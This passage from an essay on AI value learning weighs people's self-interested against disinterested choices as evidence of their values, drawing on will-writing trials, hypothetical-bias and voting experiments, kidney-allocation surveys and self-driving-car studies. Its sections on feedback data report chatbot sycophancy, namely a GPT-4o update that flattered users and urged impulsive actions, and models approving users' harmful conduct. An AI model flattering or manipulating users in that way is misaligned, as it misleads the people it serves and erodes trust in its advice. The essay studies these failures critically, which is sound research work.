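Later trials with eight law firms weaken the view that prompts work only by reminding people to give. The New Zealand Law Society's *Lawyers very influential in promoting legacy giving* reports that first-time testators gave 40 percent more when they heard that others had given, while the same message discouraged people who were revising an existing will. Describing the good a gift would do after the client's death was consistently less effective than other wordings. Asking about charities that had mattered to clients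 or their families raised donations from both parents and people without children. If all of these prompts revealed the same value, they should not have encouraged giving in some cases and discouraged it in others.

Answers to the plain question are the best evidence of values people already held, because the question gives no reason to say yes. UK Fundraising reports that in a survey for the later study, 69 percent said they would be happy for a solicitor to mention charity, and 46 percent thought solicitors had a duty to. These responses suggest that people don't regard the question as a trick, though being happy to hear about an option doesn't mean wanting to take it.

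In a further test, lawyers could ask some clients about an equally respectable recipient that few people think of, such as their old school. If gifts to schools rose as much as gifts to charity, the trial would mainly have measured how readily clients accept suggestions. The firm could also write to clients a month later and ask them to confirm or drop each gift. A gift that a client confirms in private, with no lawyer on the line, is better evidence than one she never got round to removing.

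A value learner that helps people write wills affects their choices whether or not it mentions charity. In 2019, a British firm added a message about charitable gifts to software that produces nearly 60,000 wills a year. An AI that used such software and then learned from the wills would partly be learning the effects of its own message.

### Disinterested but not impartial

An impartial choice gives everybody's interests the same weight, whatever their relationship to the chooser. The woman's will is disinterested if she expects nothing from her children in return, but it isn't impartial, because it gives each child 100,000 euros and leaves nothing to strangers who need the money far more.

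Spectator experiments can't reveal this preference for one's own children, because neither of the two workers is the spectator's child. The veil of ignorance also hides it, because people who don't know who they are can't tell which children are theirs. When both methods find that people treat others equally, that is partly because the researchers removed the reasons to do otherwise, so the finding isn't evidence that people want to treat their own children and strangers alike.

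Trusting wills above other choices leads to the opposite mistake. An AI would learn from the woman's will that her children matter enormously to her and that strangers hardly matter. It needs to know this to help her revise the will. But if she sat on a committee that allocated hospital beds, she would probably be horrified to find the AI moving her son up the list. In Harsanyi's terms, the will expresses her personal preferences, and the committee needs her ethical ones.

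As with weaker concern for the distant future, people disagree about whether such partiality is a value or a bias. Asking the woman to judge a stranger's will would help to show which view she takes. Suppose the stranger left everything to his own children. If she thinks he did right, she seems to believe that parents in general may put their own children first. If she thinks he should have given half to charity, her own will looks more like the kind of favouritism she criticises in others.

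She could accept the general rule and still dislike its results. When every parent follows it, the children of rich parents inherit a great deal and the children of poor parents very little, regardless of what they need or deserve. Her will doesn't show what she thinks of this pattern. An AI acting for her alone can still follow the rule, but one advising a government on inheritance tax also has to ask what she thinks of the pattern.

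The British trial suggests that impartial concern is less stable than partiality, at least in wills. One or two sentences from a lawyer greatly increased gifts to charity among people without children, but hardly changed how many parents gave anything. A value learner that relied on preferences that stayed the same when the wording changed would end up more confident about the woman's loyalty to her family than about her concern for strangers.

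## Errors that arise when nothing is at stake

A person gives up nothing by telling a lawyer that she would like to leave something to charity, or by dividing 100 euros between two strangers. Self-interest doesn't distort such answers much, but people also have little reason to think hard about them or to resist choosing what merely sounds good.

### Saying and paying

Hypothetical bias is the gap between what people say they would do and what they do when the choice is real. Researchers have mostly measured it with payments. For instance, they ask some people what they would pay for a cleaner river and ask others to hand over the money. People can show support for a good cause without spending anything when the payment is hypothetical, so the amounts they state tend to be too high.

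In *A Meta-analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, Murphy, Allen and colleagues (2005) combined 28 studies and found that the median stated value was 1.35 times the real one. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias*, a later meta-analysis of 462 observations from 87 studies, estimates that stated values are twice the real ones. A few extreme results may explain part of the difference between the two estimates, since Murphy and colleagues found some ratios far above the median. If the woman says she would pay 20 euros a year to protect a forest, 10 euros is a reasonable first guess at what she would really pay, but it could be badly wrong for her.

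Several recent experiments have found no significant difference between people's answers when the stakes are real and when they are imaginary. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Identifying the impact of hypothetical stakes on experimental outcomes and treatment effects*, argues that these results are less reassuring than they seem, because they usually compare average answers, while most researchers want to know how answers change with circumstances. Suppose people say they would pay 4 euros for a bag of coffee and 6 euros if it has a sustainability label, but with real money they pay 3 euros and 3.50. A test on the plain coffee alone would find an overstatement of 1 euro. It would miss that people overstate the label's effect by 1.50 euros, since the label appears to add 2 euros but really adds 50 cents. When Fitzgerald reanalysed three experiments, the error in average answers and the error in effects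 sometimes had opposite signs.

An AI studying fairness often tries to measure an effect of this sort, such as how much more the woman gives a stranger who worked harder. Even if her imaginary and real divisions match when both strangers worked equally hard, they might not match when one worked harder.

The simplest remedy is to warn people beforehand that respondents tend to exaggerate, a method economists call "cheap talk". *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias* lists it among the things that reduce overstatement, along with correcting for how certain people say they are. *Mitigating hypothetical bias in choice Experiments* (Xhakollari, Asioli and Nayga, 2025) is less encouraging. It examines twelve studies that tested a warning and published its wording. Only three found that the warning worked, and four had mixed results. Warnings seem to help most when people are judging something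 unfamiliar.

All this research concerns spending the respondent's own money. It gives good reason to distrust "I would pay 20 euros", but it can't show how far an imaginary division between two strangers differs from a real one, because the chooser pays nothing in either case.

### Carelessness and large numbers

Thinking takes effort, and a chooser with no stake gets nothing in return. According to Fitzgerald, an older review of 31 studies found that answers were almost always closer to what theory predicted when the stakes were real. But the studies rarely reported a margin of error for the difference, so some of the apparent improvement may be due to chance.

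Random carelessness mostly averages out, but careless people may all split evenly because 50 is the first number that comes to mind. An AI would then mistake their carelessness for a preference for equality. In a voting experiment, Moses Shayo and Alon Harel checked for careless choices by adding a third option to an equal and an unequal division. This option gave the decisive voter no more money and left everyone else worse off. Hardly any moral view recommends it, so the number of people who choose it gives some idea of how many of the other choices are mistakes.

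People can also read a question attentively and still ignore the quantities in it. In an American survey from the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups what they would pay to save migrating birds from dying in oil ponds. The average was $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. An AI that divided the payment by the number of birds would conclude that a bird is worth 4 cents from the first group's answers, and about a twentieth of a cent from the last group's. The respondents had probably put a price on the idea of saving birds, which was much the same however many birds there were.

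Having something at stake doesn't necessarily correct this error. Hanson notes in *Far Idealism Puzzles* that people help more when they picture one particular person in need than when they picture a large group. Showing each respondent several quantities side by side addresses the error more directly, although some people will then scale up their answers just to look consistent.

Researchers can pay participants to read carefully without giving them a reason to favour one decision over another. Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels (2020), in *What Motivates Paternalism?*, told participants in advance that they would answer eight questions about the details of the experiment, at one euro per correct answer, and that this quiz might determine their whole earnings.

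### Votes that are unlikely to decide

In 1971, the economist Gordon Tullock described a person who would never give $100 to charity but might vote for a $100 tax on everyone to fund the same charity. If the person has a 1 in 1,000 chance of casting the deciding vote, voting yes has an expected cost of 10 cents. Anyone who gets 50 cents' worth of satisfaction from supporting a good cause should vote yes. A majority could therefore approve a gift that none of them would have made alone. Economists call this expressive voting. According to the low-cost theory, it becomes more common as the expected cost falls.

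*Voting when Money and Morals Conflict* (Tyran 2002; journal version 2004) tested the theory that people are readier to vote for a donation when they are sure their own vote won't matter. In classrooms, 220 people each received about $10 and voted on whether to donate it. In one version, if enough people approved, everyone had to donate. In another, only those who had voted yes had to. Tyran varied the share of yes votes needed from 1 to 99 percent and asked people how they expected the others to vote. People who were sure their vote wouldn't matter were not the readiest to approve. Instead, people approved more often when they expected others to approve.

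Timothy Feddersen, Sean Gailmard and Alvaro Sandroni (2009) found the opposite in an experiment with 104 people. Voters earned more under a selfish option, while an "ethical" option gave the group more in total and shared it more equally. Voting required a small fee. A computer picked one of the potential voters at random and carried out that person's choice, so everyone knew their chance of deciding the outcome, which ranged from 9 to 100 percent. When that chance was lower, a larger share of the votes went to the ethical option, as the theory predicts.

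The two experiments conflict less than they seem to. In the second, selfish votes fell faster than ethical votes rose as the chance of casting the deciding vote shrank, because people could abstain. Much of the moral majority in a large group may therefore come from selfish people abstaining rather than from people changing sides. Tyran's result also has another possible explanation, because the expectations were not randomly assigned. People who favour donating may assume that others do too, which would produce the same pattern without anyone following the crowd.

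Tyran and Wagner's *Experimental Evidence on Expressive Voting* (2016) raises a different doubt about the random draw. The draw makes one person fully responsible for the result, which may push people towards the ethical option, while voters in a real election share the responsibility. Tyran and Wagner count two experiments that clearly support the low-cost theory, three that support it weakly and four that don't support it. Wiese and Jong-A-Pin's *Expressive Voting and Political Ideology in a Laboratory Democracy* (2016) adds another mixed result. Left-wing participants voted expressively for an equal distribution, but right-wing participants did not do the same for an unequal one that produced more in total. Researchers who decide beforehand which option is the moral one may miss expressive votes by people who disagree with them.

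Shayo and Harel's experiment is the most useful for judging disinterested choices, because some of its 360 participants were observers who earned the same whatever the group decided. Among voters with money at stake, support for equal shares rose from 29 percent when they had a 24 percent probability of deciding the outcome to 40 percent when the probability was 0.01 percent. That difference could fairly easily be due to chance. Among observers, support stayed between 75 and 100 percent, however likely they were to decide the outcome.

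This counts against one suspicion about spectators, that they back equality only because they expect their choices to have no effect, but it doesn't show that those choices are sincere. An observer who votes for equal shares to feel decent gives up nothing even if the vote decides the outcome, so making the vote more likely to decide gives that observer no reason to stop. It discourages such votes among people with a stake, who could lose something, but does little to change the votes of disinterested observers, whose choices the proposal relies on.

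### Not knowing what other people want

A spectator dividing money between two strangers can safely assume that both want more of it. But when spectators choose what would be good for someone else, they have to guess, and they tend to rely on their own tastes.

Ambuehl and colleagues had 303 people in Cologne each decide which options to leave open to a future participant, the chooser. In one menu, the chooser could get 15 euros in six months, 2 euros now and 12 later, or 4 euros now and 2 later. The deciders earned nothing from the outcome. They could also send advice, so they didn't need to remove an option just to express an opinion. They removed the least patient option 33 percent of the time and the most patient only 5 percent of the time.

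Most deciders meant well, and 86 percent raised another participant's payment by a euro when they could do so at no cost to themselves. But those who had been more patient with their own money in a session several days earlier imposed more patience on others. Among deciders who ever removed an option, the most patient let choosers take about 1 euro less immediately, out of a possible 5, than the least patient did. The 38 percent who never removed an option also followed their own tastes when the researchers made them pick one option for the chooser.

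Part of the problem was a factual mistake, as both the most and the least patient deciders expected other people to resemble them. The least patient deciders predicted that choosers would take about 1.30 euros more up front than the most patient deciders predicted. As a result, among those who intervened, 30 percent of the most patient quarter underestimated how many people their restrictions would affect, compared with 9 percent of the least patient quarter.

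An AI that learned from these decisions might conclude that a patient woman believes everyone ought to save, when she may only have assumed that everyone wants to. Telling her what the other person wants helps to some extent. Deciders were stricter with choosers who said they regretted being impatient than with those who were happy to be impatient. In *Knowledge and Freedom* (2024), however, deciders who learned what the affected person preferred gave their own preference a similar amount of weight. Informing the affected person worked better. Deciders intervened over 60 percent less often when that person knew everything relevant to the choice.

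How people decide for others also depends on who those others are. In *Far from free*, Brütt and Ernst (2025) had 600 Americans make similar decisions for people who were very like or very unlike them in traits such as religion, age and politics. Participants restricted both groups equally often, but they relied more on what they believed the other people wanted when those people were like them, and more on their own preferences when they were not. This is discouraging because disinterested choices are usually made about strangers. A spectator far removed from a case has less reason to be biased, but may also be less inclined to ask what the people in it want.

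### Ideals that impress other people

A generous answer can also improve a person's reputation, so a choice with no money at stake can still have a small hidden stake. Tyran and Wagner note that research on expressive voting has mostly assumed that people want to confirm their values to themselves. They think the wish to show those values to others deserves more study.

Hanson builds a much broader argument on this wish. For most of human history, what people said about distant matters had little effect on those matters but did affect what their companions thought of them. Decisions about nearby food or rivals had to work. Evolution would therefore have shaped how people think about distant things partly to impress others, and how they think about near things to help them act effectively. If that is right, the woman's concrete choices reveal more of what she wants than her ideals do, and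 an AI should learn more from the 70 euros she kept than from the even split between strangers.

Hanson says shipwrecks fit the link between distance and ideals. When a ship sank fast, people tried to save themselves, but when it sank slowly, social ideals had more influence on who survived. The example fits less well with the idea that ideals are mostly talk, because anyone who gave up a place in a lifeboat for an ideal accepted a likely death, even if he also cared what the other passengers thought.

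*Far Idealism Puzzles* also collects findings that don't fit the idea that distance makes people more idealistic. People care less about those who are socially distant and about outcomes further in the future. Power is associated with the distant way of thinking, yet in four studies lower-class participants were more generous and helpful than upper-class ones. People also make more indulgent choices for others than for themselves, except when the choice concerns the distant future or they have been reminded to balance indulgence against restraint. That last finding seems to contradict the experiment in Cologne, where people imposed patience on others. Perhaps people see a treat for someone else as a gift but a plan for their money as advice. Hanson explains the puzzles by saying that distance isn't the only thing that affects idealism.

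That answer is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test. The puzzles mostly concern the claim that distance makes people idealistic. The replications of construal level theory have also weakened that claim. Even if it is false, ideals could still serve to impress people, since helping one suffering person instead of a crowd may impress an audience very well.

One reader of Hanson's post replied that setting goals also depends on distant, abstract thinking, and that nobody could function without goals. On this view, people use ideals to plan. Someone who bets money on losing weight is risking that money to make a later, more concrete choice follow an ideal. An AI like the pantry that restocks whatever its owner eats would support the choices this person had bet money to prevent.

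The evolutionary part of the argument also doesn't establish that anyone now holds ideals because they impress others, even if that is why people first came to hold them. Parents' love for their children presumably evolved because it helped to spread their genes, but few people would call it insincere for that reason. The taste for sugar also evolved, so an evolutionary origin can't make ideals less genuine than appetites.

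Others reject the question of which preferences are real. They see a person as several processes with different goals that take turns in control. On this view, the woman wants 70 euros when the money is in front of her and fairness when she thinks about strangers, and neither preference is more truly hers. An AI that serves her would then need a way to settle the conflict that doesn't depend on discovering her true self.

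### What would tell these views apart

If ideals mainly serve to impress others, they should weaken when nobody can find out what a person chose. A researcher could test this by having some spectators divide money in front of others, some in front of the researcher alone, and some on untraceable forms. A large drop in fair divisions on the untraceable forms would support Hanson. People who filled out Konow's untraceable forms still gave fairly consistent answers about what was fair, which is mild evidence against Hanson, but Konow had no public group to compare them with.

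Finding no drop would be weaker evidence than finding one, because people may carry habits they formed in front of others into private choices, or may want to impress themselves. Changing the audience is a useful second test. If the woman favours equal shares in front of one group of colleagues and performance pay in front of another, she is probably adapting to her listeners. That is probably not the case if she favours equal shares in front of both groups, including the one that dislikes them.

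A third test is to offer her the earlier choice between a breakable and a binding promise, but without anyone else knowing which she picks. Choosing the binding one would then be hard to explain as showing off, and would suggest that she plans by her ideal. None of these tests could refute the view that neither set of preferences is the true one, since people who hold it disagree with Hanson and his critics about what the evidence could establish.

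### Why a stake is a poor remedy

Researchers usually discourage careless or showy answers by tying payment to the answers. This is easy when a question has a right answer. Ambuehl and colleagues, for example, paid deciders for correctly predicting what choosers would pick. But they could not have paid deciders for choosing correctly on the choosers' behalf, because nobody can check which choices are correct. Any payment that depends on how the woman divides money gives her a reason to favor one division over another, which reintroduces stake bias.

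Charging her to express a view has a similar effect. Suppose a form gives two strangers 50 euros each unless she pays 1 euro to change the split, and she thinks the first stranger should get 55. In the earlier model, where k is 0.05, leaving the split at 50 has a penalty of 0.05 × 5², or 1.25. A euro of her own is worth 2 to her, so she would pay at most about 63 cents, and she leaves the form alone. A richer woman who holds the same view just as strongly, but values a euro at only 1, would pay up to 1.25 euros, so she changes the split. The fee discourages people from changing the split for no particular reason, but it also makes two women with the same idea of fairness appear to disagree, because one needs the money more.

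Spectator experiments try to avoid both problems by making the consequences real for the strangers while leaving the chooser's own pay unaffected. The choice is then no longer purely imaginary, and anyone who cares about the strangers has a reason to think. But the other errors remain. The tick box changed people's divisions even though the strangers were real, and the deciders in Cologne followed their own tastes even though a real person might have to live with the result. And a spectator who doesn't care what happens to two strangers has no more reason to think hard about their real money than about imaginary money.

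## Third-party judgments as training data for AI

Companies that train chatbots already collect judgments from people with and without a stake in the answer. A paid rater who compares two answers to a stranger's question earns the same fee whichever she prefers, much like a spectator dividing money between strangers. A user who presses thumbs-up has a stake because she asked the question herself and is affected by the answer.

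Suppose the woman who kept 70 of the 100 euros asks a chatbot whether that was unfair. It could answer that she did nothing wrong, or that the stranger could reasonably have expected half. She has an obvious reason to prefer the first answer, and a rater does not. But having a stake can also put someone in a better position to judge an answer. If she asks why her dishwasher is leaking, she will soon find out which answer was right, while a rater can only judge which one sounds plausible.

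A rater's choice can also be hard to interpret. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user types "I have a flurk in my glooben!" Both answers politely ask what this means, and the rater prefers the longer one. An AI system trained only on the choice might learn that people like more detail. But the rater writes that the shorter answer seemed dismissive because it asked the user to rephrase the question in English.

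### The flattering GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after completing the release. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. Researchers call this tendency to please users "sycophancy".

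During training, OpenAI scores its models' answers using several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An example with invented scores shows how this can happen. Suppose a candid answer gets 8 points from the primary signal and 5 from users, while a flattering one gets 6 and 9. If the primary signal counts for 80 percent of the total, the candid answer wins by 7.4 to 6.6. If its share drops to 60 percent, the flattering answer wins by 7.2 to 6.8. The scores are the same in both cases, so the result depends on the weights as well as the judgments.

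The update also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of past conversations. Each change, including the use of thumbs data, had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model more sycophantic. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that this happened broadly. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account published a few days earlier, the company said that it already used thumbs data in training and that this time it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

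Users' approval influenced the launch as well as the training. OpenAI gave the new version to a small group of users, who seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy, and OpenAI's release process didn't test for it. The company launched the model based on the users' response, and later said this was the wrong decision.

This looks like modest evidence for relying on people who judge without a stake. The testers noticed that something was off, and they had no personal problem for the model to flatter them about. But they were company staff with an interest in the product, and their unease was vague. OpenAI also didn't say what its primary signal consisted of, so nobody outside the company can tell whether paid raters had been limiting the flattery.

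OpenAI's remedies included tests for sycophancy and more weight on long-term user satisfaction. Under the second remedy, the stakeholder is still the judge, but she gives her judgment later. If the woman follows flattering advice and quarrels with her sister as a result, she may rate that advice lower after a month than she did on the day. Unlike an outsider, she will by then know how things turned out.

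### Strangers' verdicts on personal conflicts

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) used outsiders' judgments to measure how far chatbots take the user's side. The version published in *Science* in March 2026 (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) added another experiment. Cheng started the project after learning that undergraduates were using AI to draft breakup texts (Stanford, 2026).

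The researchers tested eleven models between March and August 2025: OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, three of Meta's Llama models, two from Mistral, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-7B. All of these models are now old, so the figures may not apply to current chatbots.

| What the models responded to | Number | Models' average approval | Human approval |
|---|---|---|---|
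| General requests for advice | 3,027 | About 87% | 39% |
| Reddit posts whose author the community had condemned | 2,000 | 51% | 0% |
| Statements describing potentially harmful acts | 6,560 | 47% | No comparison |

The posts came from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Each post's verdict came from its top comment. The Decoder reports that, on the general requests, the models' approval rates were 38 to 55 percentage points above the human rate.

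The first row is the best evidence of a lean towards the user, though it includes only answers that clearly approved or disapproved, which for a typical model were 885 of the 3,027. The researchers report the same pattern when they count the remaining answers in different ways.

The second row is weaker evidence that models side with users than it appears to be. The human figure is zero because the researchers picked only posts that the community had condemned. The models had to give a one-word verdict, so a model answering at random would have cleared about half of the posters. Testing whether models side with users also requires posts where the community had cleared the poster. A model that clears 51 percent of condemned posters is siding with users if it clears 95 percent of the others, but guessing if it clears only 51 percent of them.

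### What flattery did to users

The published paper reports three experiments with 2,405 people. In the first two, participants imagined being the author of a condemned post and read a reply that either supported or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot over eight rounds. People who got the supportive version rated themselves 62, 43 and 25 percent more in the right in the three experiments, and were 28, 21 and 10 percent less willing to make amends, with the smallest effects in the real conflicts.

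Those comparisons are between flattery and criticism. In the live experiment, Cheng and colleagues instructed one chatbot to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". They included no balanced chatbot, explaining that people often took neutral replies as approval. Part of the difference may therefore come from the critical chatbot making people apologise more than they otherwise would.

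It is also unclear who was right in the real conflicts. In the imagined ones, strangers had at least judged the author to be at fault. No outsider had judged the real ones, and the researchers had deliberately asked about ambiguous situations. Some participants had presumably done nothing wrong, and for them, being less willing to apologise could be an improvement. The experiment is good evidence that a chatbot can change how people see their own conduct, but weaker evidence that the flattering chatbot made their view less accurate.

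Participants rated the supportive replies 9 to 15 percent higher in quality and said they were more likely to use that chatbot again. This happened even in the experiments where participants only imagined someone else's conflict as their own. A paid rater with no stake in the conflict could easily favor flattery too if she tries to picture what the user would like. Asking raters to judge whether the advice is fair to everybody involved might avoid this.

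### Whether the strangers' verdict was the right standard

Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University objected to the standard in a letter to Science in July 2026. Simanaitis Says' *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (2026) quotes Meng's point that popular online comments may not reflect how people behave in real social situations, where they are likely to flatter one another too. This is a fair point about the comparison with humans, because if the woman's friends would also have told her that keeping 70 euros was fine, the chatbot flattered her no more than they would have. But the advice could still be bad.

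In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, Cheng and colleagues agree that any single human standard is imperfect, because people use the same AI as adviser, editor, assistant and neutral outsider. They chose judges "with no personal stake in the conflict" because many users expect neutrality from an AI. They also got similar results with judgments from paid online workers.

The strangers had heard only one side, so Rawls would have thrown out their verdicts. But the missing side matters less here than one might think. People who describe their own quarrels usually make themselves look better, so a one-sided story should produce too many acquittals. Condemnation by readers who have heard only the author's version is fairly strong evidence against the author. The researchers used only condemnations, the kind of verdict that a one-sided story is least likely to distort. (Some authors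 will have exaggerated their guilt, and a few will have invented the story.)

The way Reddit reaches a verdict is a bigger worry. Readers see one another's comments before they vote, so their votes aren't independent. Commenters also write for an audience, and a cutting reply may win more votes than a careful one.

Even a perfect verdict would answer only some of the questions people ask. An impartial outsider can answer "Was I wrong?", but "Should I leave my job?" depends much more on what would be good for the person asking, which strangers are badly placed to know. For the general requests, the 39 percent therefore measures only how often human advisers approved. Cheng and colleagues say they wanted to describe how common approval is, not to define how an AI should behave.

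### Public judgments on who gets a kidney

Kidney exchanges are for patients who have a willing donor whose kidney is incompatible with them. An algorithm looks for swaps in which each patient's donor gives to another patient. Sometimes several sets of swaps would save the same number of patients. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) proposed using the public's judgments to break such ties.

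They first asked 100 online workers which characteristics a policy ought to consider. From the most popular answers they took age, drinking and general health, and made up eight patients. Another 289 people then chose between every possible pair. The researchers gave each patient a score p that fits these choices as well as possible under the formula

probability of choosing patient i over patient j = p(i) / (p(i) + p(j))

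A 30-year-old who rarely drank and had no other illness scored 1. An otherwise identical patient with a history of heavy drinking scored 0.103. The formula predicts that people would pick the light drinker 1/(1 + 0.103), or about 91 percent, of the time.

The scores measure how consistently people favour a patient, not how much more they think that patient's life matters. If everyone slightly preferred the light drinker, the gap in scores would be enormous. Freedman and colleagues therefore used the scores only to break ties, never to justify saving one patient instead of two. When they replaced the scores with nearly equal numbers in the same order, their simulations produced almost the same matches.

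In simulations of five years of matching, the algorithm found a kidney for about 62 percent of patients whether or not it used the scores. When it used them, it matched the top-ranked patients nearly twice as often as the bottom-ranked. The scores mostly affected patients whose blood types made them hard to match. The researchers called the work a proof of concept and advised against using their weights in a real exchange without involving patients, surgeons and other affected people.

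In early 2022, as the American transplant system began redesigning how it allocates kidneys from deceased donors, it invited comments on which considerations should count most. *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys* (Larkin, 2022) reports that 431 people took part. Of these, 65 percent worked at transplant hospitals, 10 percent were patients or others in the patient group, and 1 percent were in a category for the general public and others. Participants ranked medical urgency first and a short distance from the donor's hospital last. The committee in charge was still working on the weights for these considerations in January 2025, according to the network that runs the system (OPTN, 2025).

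The two projects consulted nearly opposite groups. The online workers had little to gain, but probably knew little about kidney disease. The transplant community knew a great deal, but a patient who has waited ten years has a reason to favour waiting time, and a hospital may favour rules that suit its own patients. Larkin reports the results twice, once counting every participant equally and once counting every group equally. Counting groups equally stops hospital staff from dominating by numbers, but participants still have a stake in the rules.

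### How stable the kidney judgments are

People with no stake in a choice may not have a settled view of it. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested this by asking people to choose between the same imaginary patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In easy cases, where nearly everyone agreed, people almost never changed their answer. In controversial cases, they departed from their usual answer 10 to 18 percent of the time. They also decided quickly, with the typical controversial choice taking six or seven seconds in the second of two studies.

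*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) found much the same among 404 people who completed at least three sessions. They departed from their more common answer 6 to 20 percent of the time, depending on the case. This measure can't go above 50 percent, and someone who tossed a coin each time would average 34 to 38 percent over six to ten repetitions. In the hardest cases, people were therefore around halfway between complete consistency and guessing.

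Some changes of mind are improvements. In interviews for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), two people, when asked for their reasons, changed their view on whether a patient's dependents should matter. Others said they needed more information. Keswani and colleagues found that some people came to rely on fewer considerations over time, while others seemed erratic. An AI should follow a considered change and ignore one that comes from tiredness, but a list of choices doesn't distinguish them. Asking the same question twice at least shows which answers are firm. Where the woman's answers waver, an AI could leave the decision to her or toss a coin, because her answers give it little guidance.

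Language models have tended to show less of this doubt than people do. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) gave eight models 14 choices between kidney patients, 60 times each. The models picked the less popular patient between 0.2 and 6 percent of the time, while people did so 17 percent of the time. The comparison is a little unfair, because one person answering 60 times would also vary less than a crowd. But the models rarely chose to toss a coin even when offered the option, and some ranked patients differently from most people. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for instance, favoured patients with fewer dependents. Further training on a small number of human choices brought the models' choices closer to people's, but did not fully reproduce people's uncertainty.

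### Self-driving cars for other people

The best-known conflict between the two kinds of evidence comes from a 2016 study by Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan. The people they surveyed approved of self-driving cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save more people, and wanted others to have them, but were less willing to buy one themselves.

Self-interest could explain both how people judged cars for others and how they chose one for themselves, so the judgments did not necessarily reveal their values. Suppose a self-sacrificing car adds 2 in a million to its owner's yearly risk of death, and that if everyone else had one, the owner's risk as a pedestrian would fall from 5 in a million to 1. A self-interested person could then consistently want everyone else to have such a car and not want one themselves.

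| The owner's car | Everyone else's cars | The owner's yearly risk, per million |
|---|---|---|
| Protects its passengers | Self-sacrificing | 1 |
| Self-sacrificing | Self-sacrificing | 3 |
| Protects its passengers | Protect their passengers | 5 |
| Self-sacrificing | Protect their passengers | 7 |

A purely selfish person would want everybody to have self-sacrificing cars instead of protective ones, since their own risk would then be 3 rather than 5. The same person would still buy a protective car, because it cuts their risk by 2 whatever others do. Approval of a rule for everyone is therefore poor evidence of altruism when the person approving is sometimes a pedestrian. A designer can still use the approval to learn which rule people would accept for all cars, but not to predict which car they will buy.

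Researchers later collected judgments about such crashes on a much larger scale, most famously in the 2018 Moral Machine project, and studied how to combine them into a single policy. Keswani and colleagues note that others have since used the Moral Machine data to build and test AI models for moral reasoning in various domains. These researchers thus treat judgments about imaginary crashes as evidence about morality in general, although the respondents were answering a narrow question and their answers had no consequences for them.

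### When a model learns the wrong lesson from good evidence

Even if the woman's choices reflect her values perfectly, a model may learn something else from them. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a patient who always chooses doctors who take time to explain the options, and these doctors all happen to work in family medicine. An assistant that learns a preference for family medicine instead will recommend family doctors even if they don't explain the options.

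The benchmark creates such coincidences on purpose. It first gives a model 5, 20 or 40 choices by an imaginary user, in which a value always appears with a superficial feature. For example, the user might always prefer an AI agent that avoids harm and speaks formally to one that promotes justice and speaks informally. The model then has to predict whether the user would choose a harm-avoiding agent that speaks informally or one that promotes justice and speaks formally. If it predicts the harm-avoiding agent, it has generalised by the value rather than the style of speech.

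Nine models went by the underlying value only 30 percent of the time on average, and all scored below the 50 percent expected from guessing. Larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones. Explicit instructions to do this helped somewhat, but the results stayed below chance.

The examples fit both patterns equally well, so a model that follows the tone of voice is consistent with everything the user did. Counting the value as the correct answer is a normative assumption, though an easy one to accept, since most people care more about harm than formality. The models also inferred the pattern from examples in a prompt, and a model trained on many thousands of comparisons might learn differently, especially if the coincidences vary from person to person.

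The same mistake could spoil disinterested evidence. Suppose the woman makes 40 divisions between strangers who have all worked equally hard, and always splits the money 50-50. An AI could learn that she rewards equal work equally, or just that she likes the number 50. These lessons would lead to different divisions if one stranger worked harder. Researchers can prevent some of these errors by varying whatever shouldn't matter, though they can only vary features they have thought of. Boerstler and colleagues, for example, shuffled the order of the patients and their characteristics.

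An AI can also tell the lessons apart by asking people for their reasons. Bell and colleagues used raters' written explanations, together with people's general statements about how AI should behave, to draft principles for a model. Survey participants preferred these to principles that an AI had inferred from choices alone. The woman may have thought of her reason only after choosing, so the AI needs to check it too. If she says she was rewarding equal work, the AI can show her two strangers who did unequal amounts of work and see whether she still gives each of them 50.

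## How much weight a value learner should give them

Suppose an AI uses both of the woman's choices to estimate m, the share of 100 euros that she thinks is fair. Her stake biases one choice, and the way the question was asked biases the other. Both also contain noise, the random variation that would appear if she chose again next week. Given the typical size of these errors, the AI could calculate how much weight to give each choice.

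The value learner first has to correct for the bias that a stake introduces, which is nearly always in the same direction. Suppose people like her keep 16 euros more than they think fair, on average. Subtracting 16 from her 70 gives an estimate of 54 for m, while her division between strangers gives 50. The estimate of 54 may be too high or too low, because some people take more than 16 euros extra and others take less, but after the correction these errors average out to zero.

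Let A1 be the expected squared error of the corrected self-interested choice, and A2 that of the disinterested one. Each is the variance of the bias plus the variance of the noise. If the AI puts a weight v on the disinterested choice and 1 − v on the other, and the errors are independent, the expected squared error of the combination is

v²A2 + (1 − v)²A1

This is smallest when

v = A1/(A1 + A2)

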